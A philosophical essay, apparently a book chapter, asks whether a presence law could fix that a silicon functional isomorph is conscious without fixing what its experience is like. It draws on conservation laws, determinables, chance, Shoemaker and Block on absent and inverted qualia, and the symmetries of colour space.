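Like the earlier cases, the electron is indefinite in one respect and definite in others. The imagined hen has no definite number of speckles, but it looks like a hen. The water bottle looks light and not red, and is off to one side. The same seems to hold even for experience after severe damage to spatial vision. Minds Online's *Visual Spatial Awareness Probably Requires Visual Awareness of Space* interprets the experience of a patient known as RM as indeterminate in most spatial relations, and rejects the more radical view that he did not experience objects as in space at all.

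Answer (a), taken at full strength, requires much more. If nothing but the presence of experience is settled, the isomorph's experience is not visual rather than auditory, and not pleasant rather than painful. It is specific in no respect. (A milder version would let the isomorph's organization settle some of the character, perhaps that its experience of the tomato is visual and differs from its experience of the sky. How much organization can settle is a separate question.)

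Yetter-Chappell's principle "More of the Same" might seem to get us from the ordinary cases to the extreme one. It says that if an experience can be sparse to some degree along a dimension, there is no principled barrier to its being sparser along that dimension. If an experience can leave open whether a colour is red or orange, another could leave open whether it is red, orange or purple. If our hearing can leave open the location of a cry within 30 degrees, some creature's could leave it open within 60. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and she doesn't believe there are arbitrary limits to what is possible. She uses the principle to argue that there could be visual experiences of trees that are nowhere in particular, and of the triangle Berkeley found impossible to imagine, which is neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene. She admits she can't imagine it either, but thinks some other creature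 might.

Suppose that she is right about all of these. Could we go on until nothing specific remains?

The principle, as she states it, applies to one dimension at a time. If we widen the range of hues until every hue is open, we get an experience of colour with no particular hue, but it is still an experience of colour. Going further would require an experience that left open whether it was of a colour or a sound. Small steps along the hue dimension never lead to such an experience, and colour and sound do not seem to share any other dimension that would.

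There is also a non-arbitrary limit to how much detail an experience can lose. It can always lose a little more, but that doesn't imply that it could lose all of it and still be an experience. Similarly, you can keep cutting a piece of string shorter, with no particular length at which you have to stop, but you can't have a piece of string with no length.

Ned Block objected to determinables in visual experience. Nothing normally looks *rectangular or triangular or circular*, he argued, because that isn't one way for a thing to look. Stazicker replies that a determinable has a unity that a mere disjunction lacks, so a determinable shape can be one way for a thing to look even if the disjunction of its determinates is not. This is a good reply for shapes and colours. But for an experience with no character more specific than being an experience, there would have to be something that unites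 seeing red with hearing a bell, and it is doubtful that these have the unity that colours have.

Finally, suppose that all these difficulties can be overcome and an experience could be sparse in every respect at once. By the reasoning about *V*(*R*), it would be a particular, very strange total experience that excluded both seeing red and hearing a bell. If the isomorph had it, there would be a complete fact about what it was like to be the isomorph, and answer (a) would again be false.

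Such an experience would also fit badly with the isomorph's ability to distinguish every shade that a person can. If it had the same bland experience when looking at a tomato and at the sky, experience would play no part in explaining how it tells them apart.

### Pure awareness

Some meditators report times when they were awake and aware but had no thoughts, sensations or sense of self. They often call this "pure awareness", and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger studies it under the name "minimal phenomenal experience". Taken literally, the reports seem to describe consciousness with no particular character, which is what answer (a) requires.

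The reports are hard to interpret partly because people give them afterwards. A person who remembers nothing in particular from the last ten minutes may have had an experience with nothing in it, an experience she has forgotten, or no experience. Her use of the phrase "what it was like" doesn't settle which of these is true. Perkins imagines a patient who wakes from a month of complete unconsciousness and tells a reporter that it was just like being in a dreamless sleep. His answer is natural, but it doesn't imply that he was conscious.

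The meditators insist that their episodes were not like dreamless sleep. If they know this because the episodes differed from sleep in how they felt, then the episodes felt some way, and so had a character. Their descriptions support this objection, since they mention silence, clarity, peace, wakefulness or a kind of light. A defender of bare awareness can answer that these words are metaphors, and that a person can be aware simply of having been aware. Other people would find this answer hard to refute, but it leaves little evidence beyond the meditator's conviction.

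Even if we accept pure awareness, it is not what answer (a) describes, because an experience can lack content and still have a determinate character. An experience without colours, sounds, thoughts or bodily feelings may be very simple, but that description specifies much of its character and excludes every experience that does have colours or sounds. It would be a single point in the space of total experiences, whereas the isomorph's supposed experience would not be a point in that space. We might have to add a dimension, such as wakefulness, so that pure awareness has a value on at least one.

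The meditator is also in an unusual state, during which she is presumably not identifying objects by color. If some organization does produce pure awareness in a person, a silicon system in that same state might have it too. But the isomorph of a person who looks at a tomato and says "red" is not in that state, so this would tell us little about that isomorph.

### When it is unsettled whether there is experience

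The cases so far involve systems that are definitely conscious. In borderline consciousness, there is no definite answer to whether a system is conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that such cases exist and compares them to baldness. A man with thinning hair may be neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald, and it may likewise be neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be a certain creature. Schwitzgebel distinguishes these cases from the speckled hen and the text in the margin, because it determinately feels like something to imagine the hen, however vague the number of speckles.

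His argument starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between the conscious systems and the rest, or there are borderline cases. He thinks mainstream naturalists should reject the first two. Against a sharp line, he argues that most naturalistic theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theories, for example, a creature is conscious of information that becomes widely available across its brain. Even a snail uses neural signals to coordinate its whole body, but it is unclear whether that is enough of a workspace, because no particular amount of sharing looks like the natural place for consciousness to begin.

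Many philosophers, including Chalmers, reject borderline consciousness, often because they find it inconceivable. They say that even a faint or brief experience is still an experience. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, defends borderline consciousness against two versions of this objection: Colin McGinn's, which appeals to our concept of consciousness, and Michael Antony's, which appeals to our psychology. Chin also quotes Papineau's image for the intuition, that a light is either on or not. Schwitzgebel replies that the critics are wrong to demand that we imagine a borderline case from the inside, because if we succeeded in imagining what it was like, we would have imagined a case in which there clearly was something it was like.

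Whoever is right, borderline consciousness does not support answer (a), because on that answer the isomorph is definitely conscious. If a frog is a borderline case, what its experience is like may be unsettled too, but only because it is unsettled whether the frog has any experience. It could still be settled that if the frog feels anything, it feels pain.

Borderline cases affect what a presence law could look like. Perkins argues that strong versions of dualism cannot accommodate them, though physicalists can. Suppose he is right, and that a long series of functional organizations runs from a human being's to a thermostat's, with only a tiny change at each step. A strong dualist whose presence law covers the human end must either extend it to the thermostat or accept that one system in the series is conscious while its nearly identical neighbour is not.

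## What a law that fixes only presence would say

Under a presence law, anything with a certain functional organization is conscious, but the law doesn't settle what its experience is like. It is odd for a law to stop there, so it helps to see whether physics has any similar laws before asking whether consciousness could have one.

### Newton's law is not a precedent

Many physical laws relate determinables. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is

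force = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The law mentions no particular mass, distance or force. If we put in two masses of one kilogram, one metre apart, we get a narrower law about bodies with exactly those values, which attract each other with a force of about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons.

In 1997 David Armstrong argued that laws like this one need real determinables, over and above the determinate values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument, it depends on the view that a property exists only if something has it. Mass varies continuously, so there are presumably some exact masses that nothing ever has. Newton's law still implies how strongly two bodies with those masses would attract each other. But suppose the law were just a long list of narrower laws, one for each combination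 of values. The entries for the missing masses would have no properties to connect. Armstrong concluded that the law connects mass, distance and force themselves. (He had earlier held that determinables reduce to determinates, and by 2010 he held it again.)

If laws can relate real determinables, perhaps a law can include the property of being conscious. Nobody has built a silicon isomorph, so any law that covers one must cover it as Newton's law covers a mass that no object has.

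But given exact masses and an exact distance, Newton's law yields an exact force. A law limited to determinables would imply only that any two bodies with some mass, at some distance, attract each other with some force. This is true, but it follows from Newton's law, and nobody would list it as a further law of nature.

### Steel, putty and electrons

Conservation laws are better precedents. Momentum is mass times velocity, and when two balls collide, their total momentum is the same afterwards as before. Suppose a one-kilogram ball glides at six metres per second straight into another one-kilogram ball at rest. The total momentum is 6 (in kilogram metres per second), so after the collision

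*p*₁ + *p*₂ = 6.

Conservation of momentum allows many pairs of values, including 0 and 6, 2 and 4, and 3 and 3. The law holds whatever the balls are made of, but the material determines which pair we get. If the balls are hard steel, the first nearly stops and the second leaves with nearly all the momentum. If they are putty, they stick together and each has 3. Similarly, on the two-law view, organization settles whether something is conscious, and substrate settles what its experience is like.

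Conservation of momentum and a presence law both narrow the possibilities without reducing them to one. Conservation confines the pair (*p*₁, *p*₂) to a line, and a presence law confines a system to the space of total experiences. The comparison is imperfect because a presence law fixes no exact amount of anything, unlike conservation, which fixes an exact total.

Quantum mechanics offers a different precedent. If we measure spin along *z* on an electron that is up along *x*, then on the orthodox interpretation the laws guarantee that there will be a result but give only the probabilities of "up" and "down". But physicists do not need a separate law to guarantee a result, because those probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of getting neither is 0.

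### One function and two conditions

Earlier we wrote a law that takes both organization and substrate as inputs as *E* = *L*(*F*, *S*). Now let *o* be a particular functional organization together with its current state, and let *s* be a particular substrate. *L*(*o*, *s*) is the total experience of a system with that organization and substrate, or "none" if the system has no experience. We can then state two conditions:

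- Organization fixes presence if, for each *o*, *L*(*o*, *s*) is an experience for every *s* or for no *s*.
- Organization fixes character if, for each *o*, *L*(*o*, *s*) is the same for every *s*.

If organization fixes character, it also fixes presence. The reverse does not hold, as an example with two organizations and two substrates shows. Let *T*-red be the total experience of a person looking at a ripe tomato, and let *T*-blue be a total experience in which the tomato looks blue instead. Assume that dreamless sleep involves no experience.

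| | Neurons | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Awake before a tomato | *T*-red | *T*-blue |
| Dreamless sleep | none | none |

Both cells in the top row contain an experience and neither cell in the bottom row does, so organization fixes whether there is an experience. But the two experiences in the top row differ, so organization does not fix what the experience is like.

If the only possible entries are *T*-red, *T*-blue and "none", there are nine ways to fill in a row. In four of them, one substrate has an experience and the other has none (absent qualia). In three more, the cells match. The remaining two have *T*-red in one cell and *T*-blue in the other, and these are the only rows that a presence law allows and Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance rules out.

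The table shows that the pattern is consistent, and that one function can produce it. But we could also produce it with two. Let *p*(*o*) be "yes" for the top row and "no" for the bottom row, and let *q*(*o*, *s*) give the character of the experience wherever *p*(*o*) is "yes". Then *L*(*o*, *s*) is *q*(*o*, *s*) if *p*(*o*) is "yes", and "none" otherwise. Whenever organization fixes presence, we can split *L* into *p* and *q* like this, and we can put them back together again. So we can't count the laws by looking at the table or at how we choose to write it down. (Whether two independent laws would match up so neatly is a separate problem.)

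### Why is there an experience in every cell?

Suppose the table is correct and we extend it to every substrate in which the organization could be built. Each cell in the top row would then contain an experience. There might be a single reason why they all do, or a separate reason for each cell.

Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, describes how a regularity can follow from laws without being a law. It might be a law that all *F*s are *G*, and another that all *A*s are *B*. Then everything that is either *F* or *A* is either *G* or *B*, but this need not be a third law. Similarly, it might be a law that the human organization in neurons produces *T*-red, and another that the same organization in silicon produces *T*-blue. It follows that everything with the human organization in either material is conscious. We could rely on this regularity completely to predict that the next isomorph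 will be conscious, even though there would be no presence law.

In *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, Marc Lange (2011) asks why every force conserves energy. Perhaps each force does so because of its own law, gravity because of the law of gravity and electric forces because of theirs. In that case, he calls the conservation of energy a coincidence, like two people turning up at the mall on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons. It would still be physically necessary, because the force laws together imply it. Alternatively, energy conservation might be a constraint that every force has to meet. Then the fact that gravity and electricity both conserve energy would have a common explanation.

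Lange distinguishes a constraint from a coincidence by asking whether energy would still have been conserved if there had been an additional kind of force. It would have been if energy conservation is a constraint, but if it is a coincidence, the answer depends on the new force.

In the case of the isomorph, the two-law view implies that if silicon with the human organization had not brought *T*-blue, it would have brought some other experience, because the presence law would still have held. The table does not imply this, because if the presence of experience merely follows from *L*, nothing prevents a different entry for silicon from being "none".

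We can't find out which view is true by changing the laws and looking at what happens. *Explanations by Constraint* (Lange 2023) observes that physicists often take energy conservation to be a constraint. One possible justification, which doesn't require changing the laws, is that energy conservation follows from a symmetry, namely that the laws are the same at all times, and that this symmetry would have held even if there had been other forces. A defender of a presence law needs something to play the part of that symmetry, and it is not obvious what could.

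Even in physics, the direction of explanation is controversial. Noether's theorem connects symmetries with conserved quantities, and physicists can derive either from the other. *Are Symmetry Principles Meta Laws* presents this as a puzzle for anyone who thinks that the symmetries explain the conservation laws. We can sometimes derive an explanation from what it explains, so deriving one claim from another doesn't show that the second explains the first. This weakens a quick argument for the one-law view, which is that *L* implies that everything with the human organization is conscious, and so explains why.

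Andersen (2018), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, accepts that constraints and coincidences play different roles in explanation, but denies that whether a given conservation law is a constraint or a coincidence is simply an empirical matter. On this view, the same law can play both roles in different contexts without really being either. If Andersen is right and the point carries over, the two-law view and a one-law view with the same table may disagree about the world less than they seem to. Each might be the right description for some explanatory purpose.

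### Basic laws and simple laws

A presence law could be a law in its own right without being fundamental, just as energy conservation can constrain the forces even though it follows from a deeper symmetry.

This is fortunate for the two-law view, because a law about the organization of brains is unlikely to be fundamental. Chalmers makes a similar admission about a law he proposes himself, that consciousness always accompanies "awareness". By this he means roughly that information is available to a system for controlling its behaviour and for verbal report. He thinks that fundamental laws connect properties that are more basic than awareness, or at least more cleanly defined. Even so, the law would limit our choice of fundamental laws, because we would have reason to reject any proposal that didn't have it as a consequence. (This is a limit on which theories we should believe. Lange's constraints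 are limits on what the other laws could have been.)

Chalmers also gives an argument from simplicity that bears on the table. He finds that awareness and consciousness go together in his own case. Awareness may be enough for consciousness, or consciousness may also require some further factor that he happens to have, such as being Australian or being within a hundred million miles of a star. We would dismiss such requirements as arbitrary. Chalmers thinks that requiring cell-based biology is just as arbitrary, and compares it to a version of Newton's laws in which every action has an equal and opposite reaction unless the objects are made of gold. He admits that the argument is tentative and relies heavily on assumptions about simplicity.

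The argument gives some support to the idea that the substrate makes no difference to whether a system is conscious. But it counts at least as much against the rest of the two-law view. If it is arbitrary for silicon to remove experience, it also seems arbitrary for silicon to turn red experiences into blue ones. The simplest table has the same entry across each row. Someone who thinks the substrate affects character but never presence needs a reason other than simplicity for treating the two differently.

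### Conscious because of a blue experience

Rosen's account of determinables offers another argument that presence is derived. He holds that if a thing is *G*, and *G* is a determinate of *F*, then the thing is *F* in virtue of being *G*. On his view, a cerulean ball is blue because it is cerulean. If being conscious is a determinable and *T*-blue is one of its determinates, the isomorph is conscious in virtue of having *T*-blue. A presence law would then seem redundant, as it did on the disjunctive model.

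One could resist by denying that a total experience is related to being conscious as cerulean is to blue. Squares are more specific than rectangles, but Rosen denies that a figure is a rectangle because it is a square. A square is by definition a rectangle with equal sides, so it is a square partly because it is a rectangle. If it were also a rectangle because it was a square, it would be a rectangle partly because it was a rectangle, and nothing explains itself. Likewise, if *T*-blue consisted of being conscious plus some independent ingredient, having *T*-blue could not explain why the isomorph is conscious. But this is the conjunctive model, and we have already seen that the other ingredient is hard to find.

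I think a better reply lets Rosen keep his principle. Suppose that after the collision one ball has a momentum of 2 and the other has 4. The total is 6 because the shares are 2 and 4, and the balls don't need to acquire the total separately. But if conservation of momentum is a constraint, it explains why the forces in the collision had to leave the balls with shares that add up to 6. These two explanations don't compete. In the same way, the isomorph might be conscious because it has *T*-blue, while the presence law explains why silicon with that organization had to bring some experience or other. Rosen's principle is about why a particular thing has a determinable, so it leaves open whether the determinable also appears in a law that constrains other laws.

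Jessica Wilson rejects the assumption that determinates, such as scarlet, are always more fundamental than determinables, such as red. In *Fundamental Determinables* (2012), she argues that the usual reasons for it are not compelling and that some determinables may be fundamental themselves. The usual thought is that fixing all the determinate facts fixes everything. If a patch is scarlet, it doesn't need a further fact to make it red. Wilson replies that the patch's being scarlet leaves out the fact that this same redness could have been maroon instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this argument alongside a related one by Steven French, who thinks that an inventory of the world without such facts would be incomplete, and that the most obvious way to complete it is to include determinables.

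One objection is that a fundamental inventory only has to cover what is actually the case, not what could have been. Another is that the argument would also apply to tables, which could have had slightly different parts but which few people think are fundamental. A possible answer is that we don't need to treat a thing as fundamental if lower-level facts already explain why it could have been different.

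That answer weakens the argument in the case of the isomorph. Its consciousness could perhaps have taken the form of *T*-red if it had been made of neurons, but *L* already implies this, because *L* has an entry for neurons. A defender of the argument would have to claim that the isomorph could have had a different experience with the same organization and substrate, which would require different laws. The defender would also have to claim that this possibility is part of what it is for the isomorph to be conscious.

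Still, a two-law theorist could use an idea from Wilson and French, who think a determinable and its determinates can be fundamental together, with neither prior to the other. They compare this to the way general laws combine with initial conditions. Newton's laws and the planets' earlier positions together determine where the planets are today, but neither does so alone. A presence law and a character law might depend on each other in a similar way. This would make the two-law view coherent, though it gives no reason to believe it.

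### Leaving character to chance

So far, something has always determined the character of the isomorph's experience. According to answer (b), no law does. The milder version replaces the entry in a cell with a list of chances. For silicon in front of a tomato, the list might be:

*P*(*T*-red) = 0.5, *P*(*T*-blue) = 0.5, *P*(none) = 0.

As with the electron, the certainty that there will be an experience follows from the other chances. But chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would also add up to 1, and if the 0.1 were the chance of "none", one silicon isomorph in ten would have no experience. If the chance of "none" is zero for every substrate with this organization, we can again ask whether a single reason explains that. A presence law could constrain the chances, just as it could constrain *L*.

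In one respect, a presence law would do more here than in the deterministic case. The tomato might look any of infinitely many shades, each with zero probability, just as a dart thrown at a wall has zero probability of hitting any exact point. The dart still hits some point, so an outcome with zero probability can happen. Giving "none" zero probability would then not strictly guarantee experience, and the presence law would have to rule out "none" separately.

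Suppose that the draw happens once for each system. One isomorph draws red and another, identical atom for atom, draws blue, and each keeps its result for life. (Each would have to draw a whole scheme of colours, since separate draws for the tomato and the sky might give both the same colour.) When they look at tomatoes again the next day, they are still physically identical, so nothing in their physical states could make the tomato look red to one and blue to the other. *L* must therefore take each system's past experience as an extra input.

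Electrons don't have this problem. On the orthodox interpretation, if we measure an electron's spin along *z* and find it up, the measurement leaves the electron in the state "up along *z*", so measuring it again straight away gives the same result. The electron's physical state records the outcome of the draw. If the isomorph had a physical record of its draw, the two isomorphs would no longer be identical atom for atom. We could count the record as part of the substrate, and *L* would then be an ordinary deterministic law that takes the record as an input. The chance would lie in how the isomorph came to have the record, and physics would have to account for that.

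A dualist might accept that past experience helps to determine present experience. But dreamless sleep complicates this, since there is no experience during it to carry the result forward. Either the isomorph draws again every morning, or the law makes its experience on waking depend on the last experience it had before sleep. The law also needs a rule for when a system counts as the same one. If engineers replaced the isomorph's parts over several years, or took it apart and built two machines from the pieces, this rule would have to determine whether each resulting machine keeps the old result or draws again.

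Suppose instead that the draw takes place at every moment. With ten independent draws a second, the chance that the tomato looks the same colour throughout one second is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. The isomorph's experience would flicker between red and blue while it kept saying "red", because the draws don't affect its physical state. The neuron-replacement arguments bear on whether such changes could go unnoticed. If time is continuous and there is a new draw at every instant, it is hard to see how any experience could last long enough to be of a colour.

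One option in between is that the isomorph might redraw at random times, at an average rate λ, as radioactive atoms decay. The chance that it goes for a time *t* without a redraw is *e*^(−λ*t*). If redraws come once in ten years on average, the chance of a given year passing without one is about 90 per cent. This avoids the flicker, but something still has to preserve the last result between redraws, so the law again needs past experience as an input.

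Physicalists can't accept any of these versions, so answer (b) is available only to dualists. If consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes, two systems that are identical atom for atom, in the same surroundings and with the same history, can't differ in what it is like to be them. A physicalist can believe in chance, but different outcomes must then differ physically.

### Leaving character to nothing

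In the stronger version of answer (b), the laws do not even assign probabilities to the characters the isomorph's experience could have. The experience has a brute character, meaning that it has some character or other and nothing explains why it has that one.

Brute character differs from a draw in which every outcome is equally likely. If red and blue each had a chance of 0.5, we could expect about half of a large number of isomorphs to have red experiences. If character is brute, a thousand isomorphs might all have red experiences, or alternate between red and blue in the order in which their makers switched them on, and neither pattern would be more or less surprising than any other. The steel and putty balls are no precedent for this, because although conservation of momentum gives no odds for how the balls share the momentum, other facts about the collision settle it.

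Brute character would be very implausible for human beings. As far as we can tell, tomatoes have looked much the same to each of us every day for years, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing determined how they looked. Chalmers similarly argues that a law must explain the detailed match between his experience and his cognitive processing. He also thinks our best grounds for believing in other minds come from finding regularities in our own case and assuming that the simplest laws behind them hold for everyone. If the only such law were a presence law, we could infer that other people are conscious, but not that their pains feel anything like ours.

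Someone could accept all this and claim that character is brute only in silicon, but the substrate would still have a lawful role, because it would determine whether the laws fix character at all. Laws would fix what tomatoes look like to beings with neurons, but no law would fix what they look like to the silicon isomorph.

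## How much of character functional organization fixes

So far, the presence law has settled only that the isomorph has some experience. But functional organization includes details of how a system tells things apart, and some of these may also be present in its experience. The isomorph groups tomatoes with strawberries and separates both from limes. Perhaps its organization guarantees that tomatoes and strawberries look alike to it, even if not that they look red.

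*Functionalism and Qualia* (Shoemaker 1975) is still the best-known attempt to separate whether a state is conscious from what it is like. Shoemaker was defending functionalism, the theory that what makes a state a pain or a belief is its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had objected that functionally identical states might differ in how they feel, or that one of them might not feel like anything. Shoemaker accepted that the first case, known as inverted qualia, is possible, but argued that the second, absent qualia, is not.

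### Defining the class but not its members

On Shoemaker's account, seeing something as blue requires a visual quality with a certain causal role, but the quality need not be the same in everyone. Blue things normally give a person a certain quality, which leads her to believe that there is something blue in front of her. A different quality could have played the same role, provided that her colour qualities resembled one another as the colours do. Shoemaker concedes that we therefore can't define a particular quality by its causal role.

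He thinks we can still define the whole class of qualities, because we can define similarity between them. When two tomatoes look alike to someone, she tends to believe that they are alike. When a tomato and a lime look different, she tends to believe that they differ. Shoemaker suggests that qualitative similarity just is the relation between her experiences that tends to produce such beliefs about objects. (He does not define it as the relation that makes her believe that her *experiences* are similar, because that would be circular.)

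Shoemaker holds that phenomenal characters are the properties that stand in relations of qualitative similarity and difference, and that functional organization determines those relations. This fills a gap in the second-order model of consciousness, which had no account of what makes a property a phenomenal character.

The proposal is a sketch, and Shoemaker admits that it fits perception better than pain. It also applies most easily to experiences that one person can compare, including those she remembers. But to say that tomatoes look different to the isomorph, we have to compare the experiences of different subjects. Shoemaker suggests that two people might merge into one who remembered both lives and could say whether tomatoes had looked the same in each, though whether such a merger is possible is another hard question.

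### Shoemaker's argument from introspection

Pain makes people groan and hold the sore place. It also makes them believe that something is wrong with their bodies and that they feel a certain way. Suppose a man has a state that does all this but has no felt quality. He sincerely believes that he is in pain, and he formed this belief in the same way as anyone else.

Shoemaker argues that a brain scan couldn't show that the man is mistaken, even if it revealed that he lacks some neural state that the rest of us have when we are in pain. We rely on introspection and behaviour to know that this state goes with real pain in our own case, and the man has the same evidence of both kinds. If we reject that evidence in his case, we have no grounds for relying on it in our own.

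Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If absent qualia are possible, the quality of a pain makes no difference to what the pain causes.
2. If a feature of a mental state makes no difference to what the state causes, nobody can know about that feature.
3. We know about the quality of our pains.
4. So absent qualia are not possible.

Shoemaker denies that he is treating untestable claims as meaningless. Premise 2 comes from a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about something only if it makes a difference to what we believe.

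One objection to including beliefs about qualities in the functional role of pain is that if we can't define a particular quality functionally, we presumably can't define the belief that one is experiencing it either. Shoemaker replies that he needs only the more general belief that one feels some way or other, which doesn't refer to any particular quality. This also explains why the argument, if it worked, would rule out absent qualia but not inverted qualia. An isomorph with inverted colours would still be right to believe that tomatoes look some way to it.

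### Block's hydraulic computer

Block accepts premises 2 and 3 but rejects premise 1. A computer that works by moving fluid through pipes could have the same functional organization as an electrical computer that contains no fluid. The fluid still makes a difference in the hydraulic computer, which would stop working if we drained the pipes. Similarly, the quality of our pain might be what makes us groan, while something else does the same job in a system that feels nothing. Block calls that system's state "ersatz pain".

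There are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

- My pain could lose its quality and still have the same effects.
- A different state, perhaps in a different kind of system, could have the same effects without any quality.

The possibility of absent qualia doesn't threaten my knowledge that my pain has a felt quality. It implies only that a different state, with no felt quality, could have the same effects. If that were enough to undermine my knowledge, the existence of electrical computers would prevent anyone from knowing that a hydraulic computer contains fluid. It is hard to see how I could know about the quality if my own pain could lose it and still have the same effects, but the possibility of absent qualia doesn't imply that this could happen.

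To show what ersatz pain might be like, Block imagines a body like yours with a little man in its hollow head. The man keeps the number of the body's current state on a blackboard, and a bank of lights shows him the inputs. He looks up the state and the input in an enormous table, presses the output buttons it specifies, and writes down the next state. The table describes you, so the body behaves as you would, but it is hard to believe that the whole system has a headache whenever you do.

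Block does not offer this as proof that absent qualia are possible. Like his giant look-up table, the hollow head doesn't copy the interactions among your neurons, so it is a poor model of the silicon isomorph.

In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, his 1981 reply to Block, Shoemaker maintained his conclusion and stressed that functionalism would fail as a general philosophy of mind if a state without any quality could be functionally equivalent to pain. This gives functionalists a reason to hope that Block is wrong, but it doesn't show that he is.

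A better response would return to introspection. A man with ersatz pain would believe that he was in pain as firmly as I do, so how do I know that I am not in his position? On a causal theory of knowledge, I can know it if the quality of my pain causes my belief in the normal way, even if something else could cause the same belief in another system. Someone may want knowledge to require more, but Shoemaker's premise 2 relies on the causal theory, so Block has the stronger argument. Shoemaker may still be right that no test could reveal that an isomorph lacked experience, but that would only limit what we could find out about the isomorph.

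Block's answer assumes that qualities help to cause our behaviour. A physicalist can accept this, but it is awkward for a dualist such as Chalmers, who thinks that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. On his view, the quality of a pain seems more like the colour of a computer's wires, which makes no difference to what the computer does. Block uses this comparison to describe the position Shoemaker was attacking. Such a dualist must reject premise 2 whether or not absent qualia are possible, so the argument gives dualists no reason to believe in a presence law either.

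### From a definition to a law

Block and Fodor had suggested that a functionalist might say that the laws of nature rule out inverted qualia. Shoemaker answered that this would not be enough, because he wanted a definition, and a definition has to hold in every logically possible case. If pain is identical to a functional state, it must be logically impossible to have one without the other.

A psychophysical law has to hold only in cases that the laws of nature permit, so many thought experiments that would refute a definition do not refute a law. However, the argument from introspection still fails when its conclusion is weakened from a definition to a law, because computers without fluid are naturally as well as logically possible, and the fluid in a hydraulic computer still matters.

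Perhaps there is a structure law, under which a system's functional organization guarantees both that it has experiences and that these experiences resemble and differ from one another in a particular pattern. Unlike a presence law, which guarantees only that the system has experiences, a structure law would settle that tomatoes and the sky look different to the isomorph, but not how either looks.

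If Shoemaker's definition of similarity were correct, the part of the law about similarity would be true by definition. Otherwise, it is logically possible for someone to sort tomatoes with strawberries even though the two look completely different to her. *The scrambling theorem* (2006) offers a mathematical proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences is logically possible, but leaves open whether experience and function are connected empirically. A structure law would be such a connection, so it needs other support, perhaps from simplicity or from Chalmers's arguments about fading and dancing qualia.

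### Twelve hues on a circle

To see how much a structure law would leave for a character law to do, imagine a creature that sees only 12 hues, equally spaced around a circle like the hours on a clock. Number them 0 to 11. The distance between hues *i* and *j* is the number of steps along the shorter way round:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = the smaller of |*i* − *j*| and 12 − |*i* − *j*|.

A silicon isomorph of this creature has the same 12 hue experiences, but things of a given colour may look different to it. Without a structure law, there are 12 × 11 × 10 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 ways to assign the experiences to the colours. A structure law allows only the assignments that preserve every distance.

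There are 12 × 2 = 24 of these assignments. Hue 0 can go to any of the 12 places, and hue 1 must then go to one of the two places next to hue 0. Every other hue then has only one place that is the right distance from both. Twelve of the assignments turn the circle (*i* becomes *i* + *k*) and 12 flip it over (*i* becomes *k* − *i*), where the numbers wrap around from 11 to 0. One assignment leaves every hue where it was, six leave exactly two hues where they were, and 17 move every hue.

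The structure law would rule out nearly every possibility, and the character law would determine which of the remaining 24 holds. The character law could not change how tomatoes look without moving the whole color circle.

Other spaces allow even fewer alternatives. Suppose a creature sees three shades separated by distances of 2, 3 and 4. Any rearrangement of the shades would change at least one of these distances, so the space's only symmetry is the trivial one, which leaves every shade in place. If the isomorph had the same three qualities, the structure law would determine which one each shade produced.

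One might suspect that turning the circle makes no real difference. Shoemaker has an example that suggests otherwise. Divide the spectrum into six segments, A to F, and suppose that a man called George undergoes three changes:

ABCDEF → FBCDEA → FECDBA → FEDCBA

In each change, two segments swap places and reverse direction. After the first change, George says many objects look very different, and his behaviour confirms it, because he can now easily distinguish shades on either side of the boundary between A and B that he used to confuse. There is similar evidence for the second and third changes. But after the third, all his similarity judgments are the same as at the start. He says every colour now looks the way its opposite used to, and we had good evidence for each change that led there.

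George is not yet an isomorph of his earlier self, because he remembers the old colours and talks about them. In *Qualia*, Block (1995) describes a similar case in which someone receives colour-inverting devices, gradually learns to call red things "red" again without thinking about it, and finally forgets that anything changed. Block thinks the adaptation is the most vulnerable step. A functionalist can doubt that red things keep their inverted look while all her responses to them change. If the look changes along with the responses, red things could end up looking to her as they did before the inversion.

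### Does human colour space have any symmetries?

John Locke imagined in the seventeenth century that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, and that nobody could ever know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains that such an undetectable difference is harder to arrange than Locke thought, because human colour space is more complicated than a plain circle. Each irregularity in it rules out some ways of rearranging the colours.

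Red, yellow, green and blue are "unique" hues, meaning that each has a shade that does not look like a mixture of other hues, whereas orange always looks both reddish and yellowish. A rearrangement that turned unique red into orange would be detectable, because the isomorph would say that tomatoes looked like a mixture. On a 12-hue circle with the unique hues at 0, 3, 6 and 9, only eight of the 24 rearrangements take unique hues to unique hues.

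Colours also vary in lightness. If we can swap light and dark as well, each of the eight has two versions, making 16. But yellow is most vivid when it is fairly light, while red and blue are most vivid when they are darker. Locke's inversion, which swaps yellow with blue but leaves lightness unchanged, would therefore show up in behaviour, because the inverted person would say that the most vivid "blue" was lighter than the most vivid "yellow".

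As a simplification, suppose that yellow is most vivid when light, blue when dark, and red and green halfway between. Then yellow must either stay where it is or swap places with blue while light swaps with dark. This leaves four of the 16. One changes nothing, and the others are:

- Red swaps with green.
- Yellow swaps with blue, and light swaps with dark.
- All three pairs swap.

In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer identified these as the three inversions that avoid the problem about yellow.

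However, none of Palmer's three inversions preserves the distances between hues. We can distinguish more steps of hue between red and blue than between yellow and green. The Munsell colour system reflects this by spacing five hues equally around its circle: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red and blue are two steps apart, with purple between them. Red and yellow, yellow and green, and green and blue are each one step apart. Each inversion maps red and blue onto one of these closer pairs.

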